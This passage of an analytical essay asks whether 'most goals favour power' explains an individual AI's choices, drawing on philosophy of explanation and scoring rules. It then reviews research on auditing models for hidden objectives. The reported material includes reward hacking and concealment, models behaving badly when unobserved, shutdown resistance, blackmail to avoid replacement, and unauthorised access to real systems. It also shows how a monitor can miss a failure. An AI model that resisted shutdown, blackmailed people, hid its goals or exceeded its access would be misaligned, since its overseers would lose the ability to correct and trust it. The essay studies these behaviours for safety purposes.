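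Part of the answer is that the prediction hardly depends on the exact probabilities. Albert points out that the rare arrangements that wouldn't mix are scattered in extremely small clusters among those that would, so any reasonably smooth probability distribution gives practically the same prediction. In the fork, by contrast, raising the weight on A from a third to 60% is enough to reverse the prediction.

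Another of Albert's examples is closer to the case of AI goals. If we know only that a flat contains a spatula, and we spread the probability evenly over the space, the spatula is more likely to be in the bathtub than in a kitchen drawer, because the bathtub is bigger. In real flats it is usually in the drawer, because people put it there. Albert therefore restricts his rule to systems in a given macrocondition (a condition described by large-scale properties such as temperature), so that it doesn't cover where spatulas are. Developers likewise try to give AIs particular goals. They don't always succeed, but counting the goals an AI could have ended up with is a poor substitute for finding out what its developers did.

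### Explaining an outcome without its actual cause

The best argument that a pattern can explain a single action comes from explanations that work even when nobody knows the actual cause. The main example in Sober's *Equilibrium explanation* (1983) comes from the biologist R. A. Fisher, who asked why there are about as many men as women.

Every child has one father and one mother. If 60 men and 40 women have 120 children, the men have two each on average and the women have three. Parents who tend to have daughters can therefore expect more grandchildren, and if that tendency is heritable, it will become more common. This continues until there are equal numbers of men and women. If women outnumber men, sons have the advantage and the ratio moves back.

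Fisher's explanation leaves out the actual history, such as the sex ratio in the year 1000. The population would have reached the same balance from any starting point except all men or all women. Sober concluded that an equilibrium explanation shows how the event would have occurred "regardless of which of a variety of causal scenarios actually transpired". *Causal Patterns and Adequate Explanations* gives an everyday example. A cup of coffee is at 70 degrees Fahrenheit because it has been standing for hours in an office at that temperature, and it would be at 70 degrees however hot it was at the start.

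The philosophers Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit developed a related idea called program explanation. Suppose water boils in a sealed flask and the glass cracks. Particular molecules broke it, but if they hadn't, others soon would have, because the water was boiling. In *The Program Model, Difference-makers, and the Exclusion Problem*, Pettit defines the idea this way. A higher-level property "programs" for an effect if whatever actually realises the property produces the effect, and anything else that could have realised the property would have produced it too. In the flask, boiling is the higher-level property, and a particular set of molecular motions realises it.

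"The AI wanted something on the right" is a program explanation of the AI's choice at the fork. It is true of an AI that wants B and of one that wants C, and both go right. It may be a better explanation than "it wanted B". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* describes Michael Strevens's account, on which a good causal explanation leaves out every detail that made no difference to whether the event occurred. If we are asking only why the AI went right, it makes no difference that it wanted B rather than C.

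But "most goals favour going right" doesn't meet Pettit's definition, which requires that *every* way of realising the property lead to the effect. One of the three possible goals, wanting A, sends the AI left. So an explanation can ignore whether the AI wanted B or C, but if it also ignores whether the AI wanted A, it leaves out the reason the AI went right. Having a goal would program for going right if every goal led there, as happens in Tarsney's Proposition 2 for any AI that isn't indifferent.

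Fisher's explanation has the same strength because every ratio that isn't extreme leads to balance. If only two starting points in three led there, we would also need to know where the population started. Pendergraft's *In Defense of a Causal Requirement on Explanation* describes Sober's distinction between a global equilibrium, which a system reaches from almost anywhere, and a local one, which it reaches only from a certain range of starting points. To explain a local equilibrium, we have to say that the system started within that range. Similarly, to explain why this AI went right, we have to say that its goal was one of those that lead right.

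Some philosophers deny that equilibrium explanations are non-causal. Skow (2017), in *Levels of Reasons and Causal Explanation*, separates the reasons why an event occurred from the reasons why those were reasons. If Jill throws a rock at a window and Joan catches it in her mitt, the window is intact because Joan put out her mitt. Jill's throw explains why Joan's catch mattered, but it isn't a reason why the window is intact. Similarly, Skow argues that the sexes are balanced now because the ratio was never extreme in the past, and that Fisher's account of what would have happened from each starting point explains why that was enough.

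Under Skow's distinction, the pattern at the fork explains even less. The AI went right because it wanted B, and wanting B was a reason to go right because B was on the right. Neither explanation involves C or the number of goals that favour each direction.

### Changing one thing at a time

The philosopher James Woodward proposed a test that we can apply to all these candidates. One thing causes another if some possible intervention on the first would change the second or its probability. An intervention is an idealised experiment that changes the supposed cause and affects the outcome, if at all, only through that change. A good explanation then shows how the outcome would have differed if the cause had been different.

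The test rules out facts that are true but irrelevant. The Encyclopedia gives Salmon's example of a man who takes birth control pills and doesn't become pregnant. He wouldn't have become pregnant without the pills either, so they don't explain why he didn't.

Suppose the AI wants B and would go right. The table shows the effect of making one change and leaving everything else as it was.

| The only change | What the AI does |
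|---|---|
| An observer becomes 90% sure that it wants A | goes right |
| The AI comes to want A instead of B | goes left |
| The AI comes to want C instead of B | goes right |
| Someone swaps the positions of A and B | goes left |
| Someone removes C | goes right |
| Someone adds 100 other outcomes on the left | goes right |

The AI's goal and the positions of A and B both pass the test. The observer's credence fails it, as long as the observer does nothing about it. (A developer who puts up a barrier because of a credence has made that credence a cause.)

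If C is removed, each side offers one outcome, and the junction's POWER falls from 2/3 to 1/3, the same as at A. An AI that wants B still goes right. C was therefore irrelevant to its choice, like the pills in the earlier example, and having more options on the right wasn't why it went that way.

Whether C helps explain why an AI goes right depends on what the AI cares about and knows. An AI that values B at 3, C at 2 and A at 1 also goes right whether or not C is there. But if someone removed B, it would go right for the sake of C, so C is a backup. C doesn't explain why this AI goes right while B is available, but it does explain why removing B wouldn't stop it. Woodward (2000) leaves such cases out of his discussion because backup causes raise problems of their own. For an AI still waiting to hear whether its user wants A, B or C, C can be an ordinary reason to go right. Removing C lowers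 the value of going right from 2/3 to 1/3, so the AI no longer has a reason to prefer it.

Knowing which way each goal leads lets us answer more questions about what would have happened otherwise, so a defender of patterns might argue that Woodward's approach supports their view. For example, a developer who wants the AI to go left can tell that retraining it to want A would work and retraining it to want C would not. The developer couldn't choose between these goals if they knew only that two of the three goals lead right, and not which two.

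### When the pattern does explain something

The test gives a different result for many AIs than for one. Suppose a developer trains 900 AIs, and 300 want A, 300 want B and 300 want C. The 600 that want B or C go right. If someone removes C, the 300 that want it have nothing to gain on either side. If they each toss a coin, about 150 go right, and the total falls to about 450. So 600 AIs go right partly because there is a second outcome on the right, although that outcome has no effect on any of the 300 that want B.

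The distribution of goals passes the test here as well. If the developer changes the training so that 90% of the AIs want A, only 90 of the 900 go right. But this distribution consists of goals the AIs actually have. Changing an observer's opinion about them, or the number of goals somebody could imagine, would leave the number that go right at 600.

A resource can give every AI a reason to make the same choice. Suppose both paths lead to a place where the AI can choose A, B or C, but only the right-hand path passes a charging point. An AI has a 90% chance of getting there if it charges its battery and a 50% chance if it doesn't. Every AI now goes right, whichever outcome it wants. The charging point passes Woodward's test for each of them, because without it the two paths would be equally good.

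Yet even here, each AI goes right because charging helps with its own goal, not because charging is useful for *most goals*. Suppose someone alters the charging point so that it works only for AIs heading for B. An AI that wants B goes right as before, but AIs that want A or C no longer have a reason to. Without that change, charging helps with all three goals, which explains why AIs that want different things behave alike. Instrumental convergence was supposed to explain this similarity.

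Survival and money are therefore better examples for the power-seeking argument than the number of options at the fork. An AI that needs to keep running to reach its goal would have that reason to avoid shutdown even if no other goal required it to keep running. Other possible goals matter only to someone judging whether an AI with an unknown goal has the same reason.

### One agent or a selection of agents

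Two participants in an online discussion of Turner and Tadepalli's work disagreed about whether its theorems concern a particular agent. One argued that they concern something more like a collection of agents. If we pick the setting θ at random, we will usually get an agent that seeks power, but this doesn't show that a given agent is likely to seek power. Developers train systems to concentrate the probability on the few settings they like, rather than picking settings at random.

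This participant imagined a game in which an agent can stop or continue at each step, and each possible goal rewards it for stopping at one particular step only. At step 436 of a million-step game, 999,564 goals favour continuing. A developer can still reward the agent for stopping at step 436, and the theorems don't really prevent this.

The other participant replied that θ belongs to the training procedure, not to the agent, so the theorems do not compare different agents. But they agreed that Turner's results alone support only the claim about selecting from an ensemble. Both thought that Krakovna and Kramar's theorem came closer to a claim about particular agents, though the first participant pointed out that it fails if training favours some of the compatible goals over others. By the end they attributed much of their disagreement to terminology.

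They were right that it was partly about words, but the count doesn't explain a single action under either choice of words. Suppose a delivery robot goes wherever its user tells it. If most addresses in the town lie to the right of the depot, then most of the robot's possible settings send it right, even if it is the only robot in town. The layout of the town may explain why the robot usually turned right last year, if its users ordered deliveries to all parts of town. But this morning it turned right because somebody typed in the bakery's address, and it would have taken the same route if the bakery had been the only building on that side of town.

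### What each position can claim

Woodward's test doesn't count against the forecaster, who claimed only that the 2/3 was a reasonable prediction. But if an AI has just resisted shutdown, knowing that most goals favour staying on doesn't help an investigator work out what to change in that AI. Knowing the AI's goal would help, and so would knowing what about its situation made resistance serve that goal.

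Thorstad's objection holds for a single AI with a settled goal, since facts about rearranged values can change without changing what it does. Across a group of AIs, other goals still affect how many behave in a certain way when some of the AIs actually have those goals.

People who think the AI's situation explains its action can point out that swapping A and B changes what an AI that wants B does. Their case is stronger when every goal favours the same action, because we can then explain the action without knowing which goal the AI has. If only most goals favour it, the explanation also needs the AI's actual goal. The number of options on the right gives an AI a reason to go there only if it has some use for the extra ones, for instance because it doesn't yet know which it will want.

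## Why developers and outsiders rank the same states differently

Two people can agree on every detail of an AI's situation and still disagree about which of its options would give it more power. A state's POWER is how well an AI could do from that state, averaged over a distribution of goals, so it is undefined until someone specifies the distribution. Turner and colleagues add the distribution to the word POWER as a subscript, and Thorstad adds the letter c, for somebody's credences about the reward. Similarly, the average travel time from a house depends both on the roads, which are the same for everyone, and on where the residents need to go.

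Turner and colleagues demonstrate this using an extreme case in the environment with two rooms and a shutdown state. They put all the weight on a single goal, which gives a reward of 1 for every step the AI spends shut down and 0 for anything else. The shutdown state then has a POWER of 1, the maximum possible, because no state gives a reward of more than 1 per step. An AI that has entered one of the rooms can't reach the shutdown state, so every state in the rooms has a POWER of 0.

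With independent random rewards, the ranking reverses even though the environment is the same. Shutdown has a POWER of 1/2, while a state in the right-hand room from which the AI can settle in either of two places has a POWER of 2/3.

### One AI and two observers

The same reversal can happen with less extreme credences. An outsider knows nothing about the training of the AI at the fork and gives each of the three goals a credence of 1/3. The developer trained the AI to want A and is fairly confident that the training worked.

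| | Outsider | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| Credences in A, B and C | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.9, 0.05, 0.05 |
| POWER at A | 1/3 | 0.9 |
| POWER at the junction | 2/3 | 0.1 |
| Power-seeking move | right | left |
| Forecast | right, with probability 2/3 | left, with probability 0.9 |

In this example, POWER at A is the observer's credence that the AI wants A, and POWER at the junction is one minus that credence. Anyone whose credence in A is above 1/2 therefore ranks A above the junction.

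If the AI wants A, it goes left either way, which counts as seeking power according to the developer's figures and as giving up power according to the outsider's.

If the AI goes right, both observers rule out A, because they know that an AI that wanted A would have gone left. Each then has a credence of 1/2 in B and 1/2 in C, and gives A a POWER of 0 and the junction a POWER of 1. This single observation removes their disagreement. Seeing the AI go left would also have removed it, since both would then have been certain that it wanted A.

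They agree so quickly because both assume that the AI never makes a mistake. If they instead assume that it takes the wrong turning one time in ten, whatever its goal, seeing it turn right lowers the outsider's credence in A from 33% to about 5%, but the developer's only from 90% to 50%. The developer now finds failed training and a wrong turning equally likely explanations, having given each a one in ten chance beforehand. If they put the AI back at the start and it turns right again, the developer's credence in A falls to 10%, assuming that one mistake doesn't make another more likely.

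### Scoring the two forecasts

Once the AI has moved, we can compare the forecasts with a scoring rule, which gives each forecaster a penalty based on what they predicted and what happened. Under the logarithmic rule, the penalty is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave to the actual result. This rule is *strictly proper*, which means that forecasters minimise their expected penalty only by reporting what they believe (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025, *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*).

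| What the AI does | Outsider's penalty | Developer's penalty |
|---|---|---|
| goes left | −ln(1/3) = 1.10 | −ln(0.9) = 0.11 |
| goes right | −ln(2/3) = 0.41 | −ln(0.1) = 2.30 |

The developer scores better than the outsider if the training worked and worse if it failed. The gap between their scores is wider if it failed (1.90, compared with 0.99) because the logarithmic rule penalizes confident mistakes heavily. A developer who had been 99% sure that the training had worked would receive a penalty of 4.61 if it failed.

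One result is weak evidence about who had the better forecast, since things with a 10% chance sometimes happen. A fairer comparison would use many AIs with the same training. If 90% of them go left, the developer's average penalty is 0.33 and the outsider's is 1.03. The developer has the lower average penalty as long as more than about 66% go left.

Near that threshold, whether the developer or the outsider does better depends on the scoring rule. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that proper scoring rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently, however much data there is. The Brier score, one such rule, is the squared difference between the forecast probability of an event and the result, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If 64% of the AIs go left, the outsider does better under the logarithmic rule (0.85 against 0.90, where lower is better), but the developer does better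 under the Brier score (0.30 against 0.32).

### Observers who favour no outcome

The developer and the outsider disagree because the developer favours outcome A. Tarsney proves in his Proposition 5 that even observers who treat all the outcomes alike can disagree.

His proof compares two positions. With three outcomes, the AI in the first position can rule out any one of them, leaving a 1/2 chance of each of the other two. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 3/5, leaving 1/5 for each of the others. Which position is better depends on how many outcomes the AI likes.

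| The AI's goal | Expected value of ruling out one outcome | Expected value of promoting one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: two outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0 | 1 | 4/5 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1 and two are worth 0 | 1/2 | 3/5 |

An AI that is easy to please rules out the only outcome it dislikes and is then sure to get one it likes. If it promoted an outcome instead, it would still have a 1/5 chance of getting the bad one. An AI that is hard to please would rather promote the only outcome it likes, because ruling out a bad one gives it only an even chance of getting the good one.

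Suppose one observer is sure that the AI is easy to please and another is sure that it is hard to please. Neither knows which outcome is the exception, so each gives all three the same chance. Swapping the outcomes would leave both observers' credences unchanged, yet they make opposite predictions. (Tarsney's conditions don't allow an observer to rule out any region of goals completely. Each observer can satisfy them by keeping a tiny probability for all the other goals, which hardly alters the forecasts.)

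The same reversal happens with any larger number of outcomes. With *n* outcomes, an AI that is easy to please compares 1 with (*n*+1)/(*n*+2), and an AI that is hard to please compares 1/(*n*−1) with 3/(*n*+2).

A complete ranking of positions by power would have to put one of these two above the other or rank them equal. In each case, some observer who treats all outcomes alike would expect the AI's choice to go against the ranking. Tarsney considers a natural candidate, which averages, over every set of outcomes, the highest probability that the AI could give to that set. In the example, an AI in the first position can give any single outcome a probability of 1/2 and any pair a probability of 1, while in the second position the figures are 3/5 and 4/5. Averaged over all eight sets, including the empty set and the set of all three outcomes, the first position scores 0.69 and the second 0.65,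 but an AI that is hard to please chooses the second.

Tarsney's explanation is that different goals call for different kinds of power, which are hard to compare. Some agents mainly need protection against a few terrible outcomes, and others need a way to bring about a few excellent ones. He concludes that if we define power without considering where the agents' goals come from, our definition will either leave some positions unranked or fail to predict what the agents choose.

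Averaging over the two kinds of AI doesn't solve this. An observer who is 40% confident that the AI is easy to please gets an average value of 0.70 for the first position and 0.68 for the second. This observer ranks the first position higher, but thinks there is a 60% chance that the AI will choose the second.

### What the observers disagree about

The developer and the outsider agree about which outcomes the AI can reach from each state of the fork, and about what each state is worth under each goal. The AI's actual goal, and so what each state is worth to this AI, doesn't depend on the observer. But neither of them knows that goal, and they have different credences about it. They therefore calculate different values for the POWER of each state, differ about which move counts as seeking power, and make different forecasts. When the outsider says that the junction offers more power and the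 developer denies it, neither is mistaken about the junction. They disagree about what the AI's goal is, which has a right answer even if nobody can find it out yet.

Observers who share a goal distribution can still rank states differently if they have different views of the AI's abilities. POWER normally assumes an optimal agent, and Turner and colleagues admit that this sometimes gives odd results. For example, a person could follow a policy that buys the winning lottery ticket, but it would be wrong to say that the person has the power to win the lottery. Turner and colleagues therefore define a second version of POWER, which uses the best policy the agent knows about.

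In one example, an agent can go left, where there are two outcomes that are easy to find, or right, where there are three. One outcome on the right is easy to find, but each of the other two requires one exact action out of 10 to the power of 10¹⁰. If the rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, an optimal agent can expect a reward of 2/3 on the left and 3/4 on the right. An agent that will never discover the two hidden outcomes can expect only 1/2 on the right. An outsider who assumes that the AI is optimal therefore ranks the right higher, while a developer who knows its limits ranks the left higher.

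### Two kinds of argon

Entropy in physics also depends on the observer. It measures how many microscopic arrangements of a system fit a large-scale description of it, such as its temperature and pressure. Suppose a box has a partition down the middle and gas at the same temperature and pressure on both sides. Removing the partition increases the entropy by a fixed amount if the gases are different, no matter how alike they are, but doesn't increase it at all if they are the same. Physicists call this sudden jump the Gibbs paradox, after J. Willard Gibbs, who discussed it in the 1870s.

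Jaynes (1992), in *The Gibbs Paradox*, imagined two kinds of argon that differ only in whether they dissolve in a rare element called Whifnium. Nobody has discovered Whifnium yet, so today's chemists can't tell the two kinds apart, and they report no change in entropy when the two kinds mix. Chemists who have Whifnium will say that the entropy increases, even if every atom follows the same path as before. According to Jaynes, both groups are right. Entropy describes the size of a class of arrangements, not the one arrangement the atoms are actually in, and the two groups use different classes because they can measure and control different things.

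A piston made of Whifnium lets one kind of argon through and holds back the other, which can then push the piston and do work. With a second piston that lets through only the other kind, the chemists could obtain all the work their entropy figure predicts. For 40 grams of argon at room temperature, half of each kind, that is about 1,700 joules, enough to lift a one-kilogram weight about 175 metres. Someone who didn't know there were two kinds would think the chemists had broken the second law of thermodynamics. Jaynes compares this to fishing, where the number of fish someone can catch is an objective fact but depends on what they know about fish.

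*The Gibbs Paradox* explains well how two observers can give different figures for the same thing without either being wrong. *Yet another resolution of the Gibbs paradox* (2001) likewise holds that a system has many entropies. In *The Gibbs Paradox and Particle Individuality*, Dieks (2018) reports that there is now a consensus that the thermodynamic version of the paradox isn't mysterious, though a version in statistical physics still attracts attention. POWER is similar to entropy in that it belongs to a state together with a distribution.

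But the two groups of chemists are predicting different things. Each group can use its entropy figure to predict correctly how much work it can get from the gas with its own equipment. The observers at the fork are both predicting which way one AI will turn, and what the AI can do doesn't depend on what either observer can detect. When it moves, one forecast will turn out better than the other.

What the observers can do to the AI is a closer parallel to the work done by the gas. Suppose each observer has one barrier to stop the AI from getting what it wants. The outsider blocks the right-hand path and the developer blocks the left. If the AI wants A, only the developer's barrier makes any difference.

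Knowledge gives this kind of control only to someone who can act on it. Bhattacharjee, Ray and Šafránek (2025) make a related point about gases in *Work and entropy of mixing in isolated quantum systems*. An observer who learns that a gas contains two types of particle will assign it a higher entropy, but can't extract any more work if their measurements still don't distinguish the types. Similarly, an outsider who hears about the AI's training but has no barrier gets a better forecast and no more control. (Jaynes's argument also needs changing for quantum gases. In *Mixing indistinguishable systems leads to a quantum Gibbs paradox*, Yadin, Morris and Adesso (2020) show that an observer can extract work from mixing two such gases even without being able to tell them apart.)

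### How to handle the disagreement

We could accept that POWER is relative to a distribution and always state which one we are using. The definition requires this anyway, and it prevents people from mistaking a disagreement about the AI's goal for one about its surroundings. But people could still choose a misleading distribution.

Suppose the developer sets up a monitoring tool that raises an alarm whenever the AI moves towards more POWER, calculated with the developer's credences. Suppose also that the training has failed and the AI's goal is B. When the AI goes right, the tool raises no alarm, because the AI is moving towards a state with a POWER of 0.1 when it could have had 0.9. The developer's credences assume that the training probably worked, so they are least useful when it didn't, which is when the developer most needs a warning. The tool would have raised the alarm if it had used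 the outsider's credences.

A stricter approach is to rank two states only when all reasonable distributions agree. They agree if the junction also gives access to A. The outsider then compares 1/3 at A with 1 at the junction, and the developer compares 0.9 with 1. No goal does worse at the junction than at A, as in Tarsney's results about positions that include all of another position's options, so no weighting of the goals can rank the junction lower. This kind of ranking is the best one to use in an argument between people with different credences because it doesn't require anyone to trust the developer.

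The approach rarely applies. In the ordinary fork, if one reasonable person's credence in A is above 1/2 and everyone else's is below 1/2, it gives no ranking. It also needs some way to decide who counts as reasonable.

Turner and colleagues say that a claim holds for "most distributions" if it holds for a majority of the rearrangements of each distribution. *Categorical-measure-theoretic approach to optimal policies tending to seek power*, a critique posted online, objects that this is far from what people ordinarily mean by the phrase. Its author would prefer to weight the space of all distributions in some broad and neutral way and measure the share in which one state has more POWER than another. No uniform weighting of that space exists, and the two substitutes the author tried both gave too central a place to the uniform distribution over rewards, but the author remains optimistic that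 a better one exists.

Turner and colleagues mention another limitation of majorities in a footnote. Most distributions may give shutdown less POWER than a state in the left-hand room, and most may give that state less POWER than one in the right-hand room. But these may not be the same distributions, so the theorem doesn't show that most distributions agree with the whole ranking.

An outsider who wants to predict what the AI will do may do better to defer to the developer, who knows more. *The role of the information set for forecasting* (Holzmann and Eulert, 2014) proves that additional information never worsens the expected score of an ideal forecast under a strictly proper scoring rule, and improves it whenever it changes the forecast. But the result is for ideal forecasts. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (2026) states it for two forecasters who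 both make the best possible use of what they know, and *Eliciting Expertise without Verification* (2018) assumes that everyone starts from the same credences.

A real developer may not meet these conditions. They may be overconfident about their methods, or have commercial reasons to sound more confident than they are. An outside tester may also have seen behaviour that the developer hasn't, in which case each knows something the other doesn't.

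Adopting the developer's credences reduces the outsider's average penalty under the logarithmic rule from 1.03 to 0.33 if 90% of AIs with this training go left, but raises it from 0.82 to 0.98 if only 60% do. Moving halfway, to a credence of about 62% in A, lowers the outsider's original penalty in both cases, to 0.53 in the first and 0.67 in the second.

Partial deference is therefore sensible for an outsider who can't check how well the training works. Outsiders have less need to defer if they can see how earlier AIs with the same training behaved, because that record is evidence about whether the developer's 90% is realistic.

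## Experiments and incidents in which the AI's goal was known or investigated

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues describe training a language model to pursue a form of reward hacking, which means earning high scores from the process that grades an AI's answers without doing what its developers want. They trained the model further to conceal this objective, then challenged four teams who didn't know the objective to find out what was wrong with the model. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that three of the four teams found it.

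Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a later round of the game, in which one hidden motivation produced dozens of odd habits. The model put chocolate into every recipe, asked for tips and broke coding conventions.

In the original game, the objective was shaping the model's answers before any team suspected it. Three teams later identified the objective. Their discovery didn't change the model, but it explained why such unrelated habits occurred together, which a longer list of habits wouldn't have done.

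### Audits by AI systems

A human team can play this game only once, because people who know the answer can't look for it again. Researchers have therefore turned to AI auditors. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), an AI auditor that could chat with the model, analyse data and inspect the model's internals solved the game of Marks and colleagues 13% of the time. It tended to stick to its early hypotheses. Running many auditors in parallel and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42%.

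In earlier versions of the game, tools for inspecting the model had helped auditors trace its odd behaviour back to the training data responsible. Anthropic's 2026 auditor had no access to that data, but it had a new tool that turns a model's activations, the numbers it computes between reading a prompt and producing an answer, into a written explanation. A second system tries to reconstruct the activations from the explanation alone, and the training favours explanations that allow it to do so. The auditor found the hidden motivation 12% to 15% of the time with the tool and less than 3% of the time without it, even when it had other inspection tools. The explanations are sometimes wrong, and Anthropic tries to confirm them by other methods before relying on them.

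Sheshadri and colleagues tested AI auditors on a wider range of models. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, and trained them not to confess. The auditor investigated a model and then submitted ten guesses about its planted behaviour. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs when it could only chat with the model. The best additional tool, which used another AI to write many varied passages for the model to continue, raised this to 58%.

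The results depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models to adopt and hide the behaviour. Averaged over all the tools, the auditor succeeded 51.3% of the time with the easiest group of models, which had learned the behaviour from documents describing it. It succeeded 22.2% of the time with the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and had received more effective training against confessing. Both groups had the same 14 behaviours.

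This makes it hard to say how well auditors would find goals that nobody had planted. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that planting a behaviour changes a small and fairly readable part of a model, whereas a behaviour that emerges in ordinary training may be more diffuse and harder to find. Many of the planted behaviours are also habits rather than goals, such as becoming peppier as a conversation goes on. Only a few resemble one model's secret goal of getting its users attached to it.

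### Looking for the wrong goal

An auditor's expectations can distract it from what a model is doing. In one condition, Sheshadri and colleagues gave their auditor summaries of conversations produced by Petri, an auditing program whose standard scenarios mostly involve opportunities for high-stakes sabotage. Auditors that read the summaries questioned the model only about a third as often as those that didn't. Half of them used their questions to test ideas taken from Petri, such as self-preservation, which the other auditors almost never raised. Auditors detected one planted behaviour, withholding information from users who might harm animals, in 60 of 64 runs without the summaries and in 37 of 64 with them.

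Auditors also report goals that nobody planted. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) describes an auditor that examined Llama-70B, an ordinary language model with no planted quirk. When the instructions forbade the model to deny having a goal, the auditor concluded that there was no hidden quirk in only 8% of cases. It usually reported a goal of maximising user engagement, which the model had made up. Under two other sets of instructions, the auditor still reported a quirk about half the time. An auditor that reports a goal may therefore not have found the cause of the model's behaviour.

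In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) had a human and an AI auditor examine five models together. The pair identified all three that the researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic and raised no false alarms about the two harmless ones. But the saboteurs had no training in concealment, so this was easier than the game with the hidden objective.

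An auditor who questions two different models sometimes gets the same evidence from both. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained five models to misbehave only when their instructions suggested that nobody would review their answers. One, for example, stopped warning users about obvious dangers when given such instructions. Each model had a counterpart that behaved well whatever the instructions. Ten standard methods of coaxing out hidden behaviour couldn't distinguish the five models from their counterparts.

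Turner and colleagues then retrained a small share of each model's parameters on blatant examples of the misbehaviour. The models that already had the hidden behaviour took it up more strongly than their counterparts without it. The method also worked on behaviour that nobody had planted. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes pretends to have run code, and retraining 5% of its adjustable parameters brought out 64% as much of this behaviour as retraining all of them. The 5% retraining brought out no angry outbursts or recommendations of hard drugs, which an earlier search had also failed to find.

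Changing a model slightly can reveal a difference that questioning misses, but the auditor has to think of a behaviour before writing examples of it. Kane and colleagues also haven't compared their method with others in a realistic audit. And a model can tend to pretend it ran some code without this serving any goal.

### Models that interfered with their own shutdown

In 2025, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, tested thirteen models in which nobody had planted a goal. They gave each model a series of maths problems and, partway through, warned it that asking for the next problem would shut it down. They counted a model as resisting if it answered later problems anyway. According to Thorstad, the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

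Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), two researchers at Google DeepMind, considered a simpler explanation for the models' resistance to shutdown than a desire to survive. In *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, they asked whether the models might have resisted because shutdown would stop them from solving the problems the user had given them, and the instructions didn't make clear whether finishing the problems or allowing shutdown mattered more. They built a similar test and recorded how often Gemini 2.5 Pro complied as they varied it.

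| Version of the test | Immediate compliance in 1,000 runs |
|---|---|
| Shutdown interrupts the task, with no advance instruction about it | 7% |
| The user says in advance that the model must allow shutdown | 84% |
| The user adds that this takes priority over all other instructions | 100% |
| The user also says that the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Shutdown comes only after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

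The 7% covers only runs in which the model complied immediately. Rajamanoharan and Nanda counted everything else as a failure, including the model's attempts to save its work or submit its answers early, so the model did not necessarily sabotage its shutdown in the other 93% of runs. The two sets of rates aren't directly comparable because Palisade counted only successful resistance.

The last two rows are the most informative. If the model had resisted mainly to survive, it should have resisted more when threatened with being wiped, and it should have had as much reason to resist after finishing the task as before. It complied every time in both versions. The model's written reasoning is also evidence against survival as the main motive. When it failed to comply after being told in advance to allow shutdown, it wrote that it needed to complete its task or avoid losing its progress. In 89%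 of these cases, its reasoning also included speculation about whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge.

This is close to the test of changing one thing at a time, though the researchers sometimes changed more than one. The version that gave shutdown priority also explained more clearly how to comply, because the model had sometimes stopped responding altogether, believing the user wanted this. That explanation may account for some of the rise from 84% to 100%.

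A thousand compliant runs also can't exclude a weak desire to survive. The chance of seeing no resistance in a thousand runs would be about 1 in 23,000 if the model resisted 1% of the time, but 37% if it resisted 0.1% of the time. A desire that always gave way to clear instructions would not show up in this test. Rajamanoharan and Nanda accept that their results are compatible with a mild preference for self-preservation.

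The same wording eliminated resistance in o3 and o4-mini, with 500 runs of each version. In a small replication, BlueDot's *Shutdown resistance revisited*, o4-mini's resistance fell from about 15% to zero, with 100 runs before and 100 after the change. Neither team tested Grok 4, the model that resisted most in Palisade's experiments. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced resistance to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4 resisted 67% of the time when Palisade clarified that it should comply even if this interfered with its task, and 2% of the time when shutdown was to take priority over "literally any other instruction". So unclear priorities may not fully explain Grok 4's resistance, though that resistance also depended heavily on the wording.

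Palisade's researchers say they never claimed to have found a general desire to survive, and agree that much of the resistance came from the models' drive to complete the task. The remaining disagreement is about how worrying that is. One commenter on the re-analysis argued that instrumental convergence predicts that an AI will avoid shutdown because it would interrupt a task. An AI could do this without any lasting goal, by receiving a different task in each session and working out each time that it had to keep running.

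One of the investigators replied that a goal the AI takes from its instructions is much less dangerous than one it keeps across contexts, because developers who can set an AI's goal in plain language can also tell it that allowing shutdown comes first. The commenter doubted that developers could anticipate every harmful shortcut when writing such instructions.

On the commenter's account, a goal distribution could describe how often users actually assign each kind of task. As with the delivery robot's addresses, that could help explain a pattern across many sessions, but not why a model resisted in one of them. The table also shows that giving an AI tasks that require it to keep running doesn't guarantee resistance, since advance instructions changed the behaviour even though the maths tasks stayed the same.

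Another commenter pointed to an experiment by Anthropic in which AI models learned that a company was about to replace them. Most of them blackmailed a fictional executive, even when they had no explicit goal and the replacement would share their goals. Some reasoned that they had been good for the company, so shutting them down must be bad. Others distrusted what the company said about the new model, or asserted that self-preservation was critical. Anthropic couldn't tell how much of this behaviour came from a desire to survive and how much from bad reasoning or suspicion of the set-up. The experiment is better evidence for self-preservation than the maths test, but no investigator has isolated self-preservation as the cause.

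Restraint in such tests is also hard to interpret. Anthropic used its new tool on runs of a similar test in which Claude chose not to blackmail anyone, and the tool's explanations suggested that Claude suspected the scenario was staged even when it didn't say so.

### What developers found out about their own systems

Developers face the same difficulty when an AI misbehaves outside a planned experiment. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) examines four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models were taking part in security exercises and had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access.

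In July, Anthropic said the models had apparently attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation, as they had repeatedly stated in their written reasoning. By September, Anthropic had changed its mind and regretted relying on Claude's statements to make such strong claims about what Claude believed.

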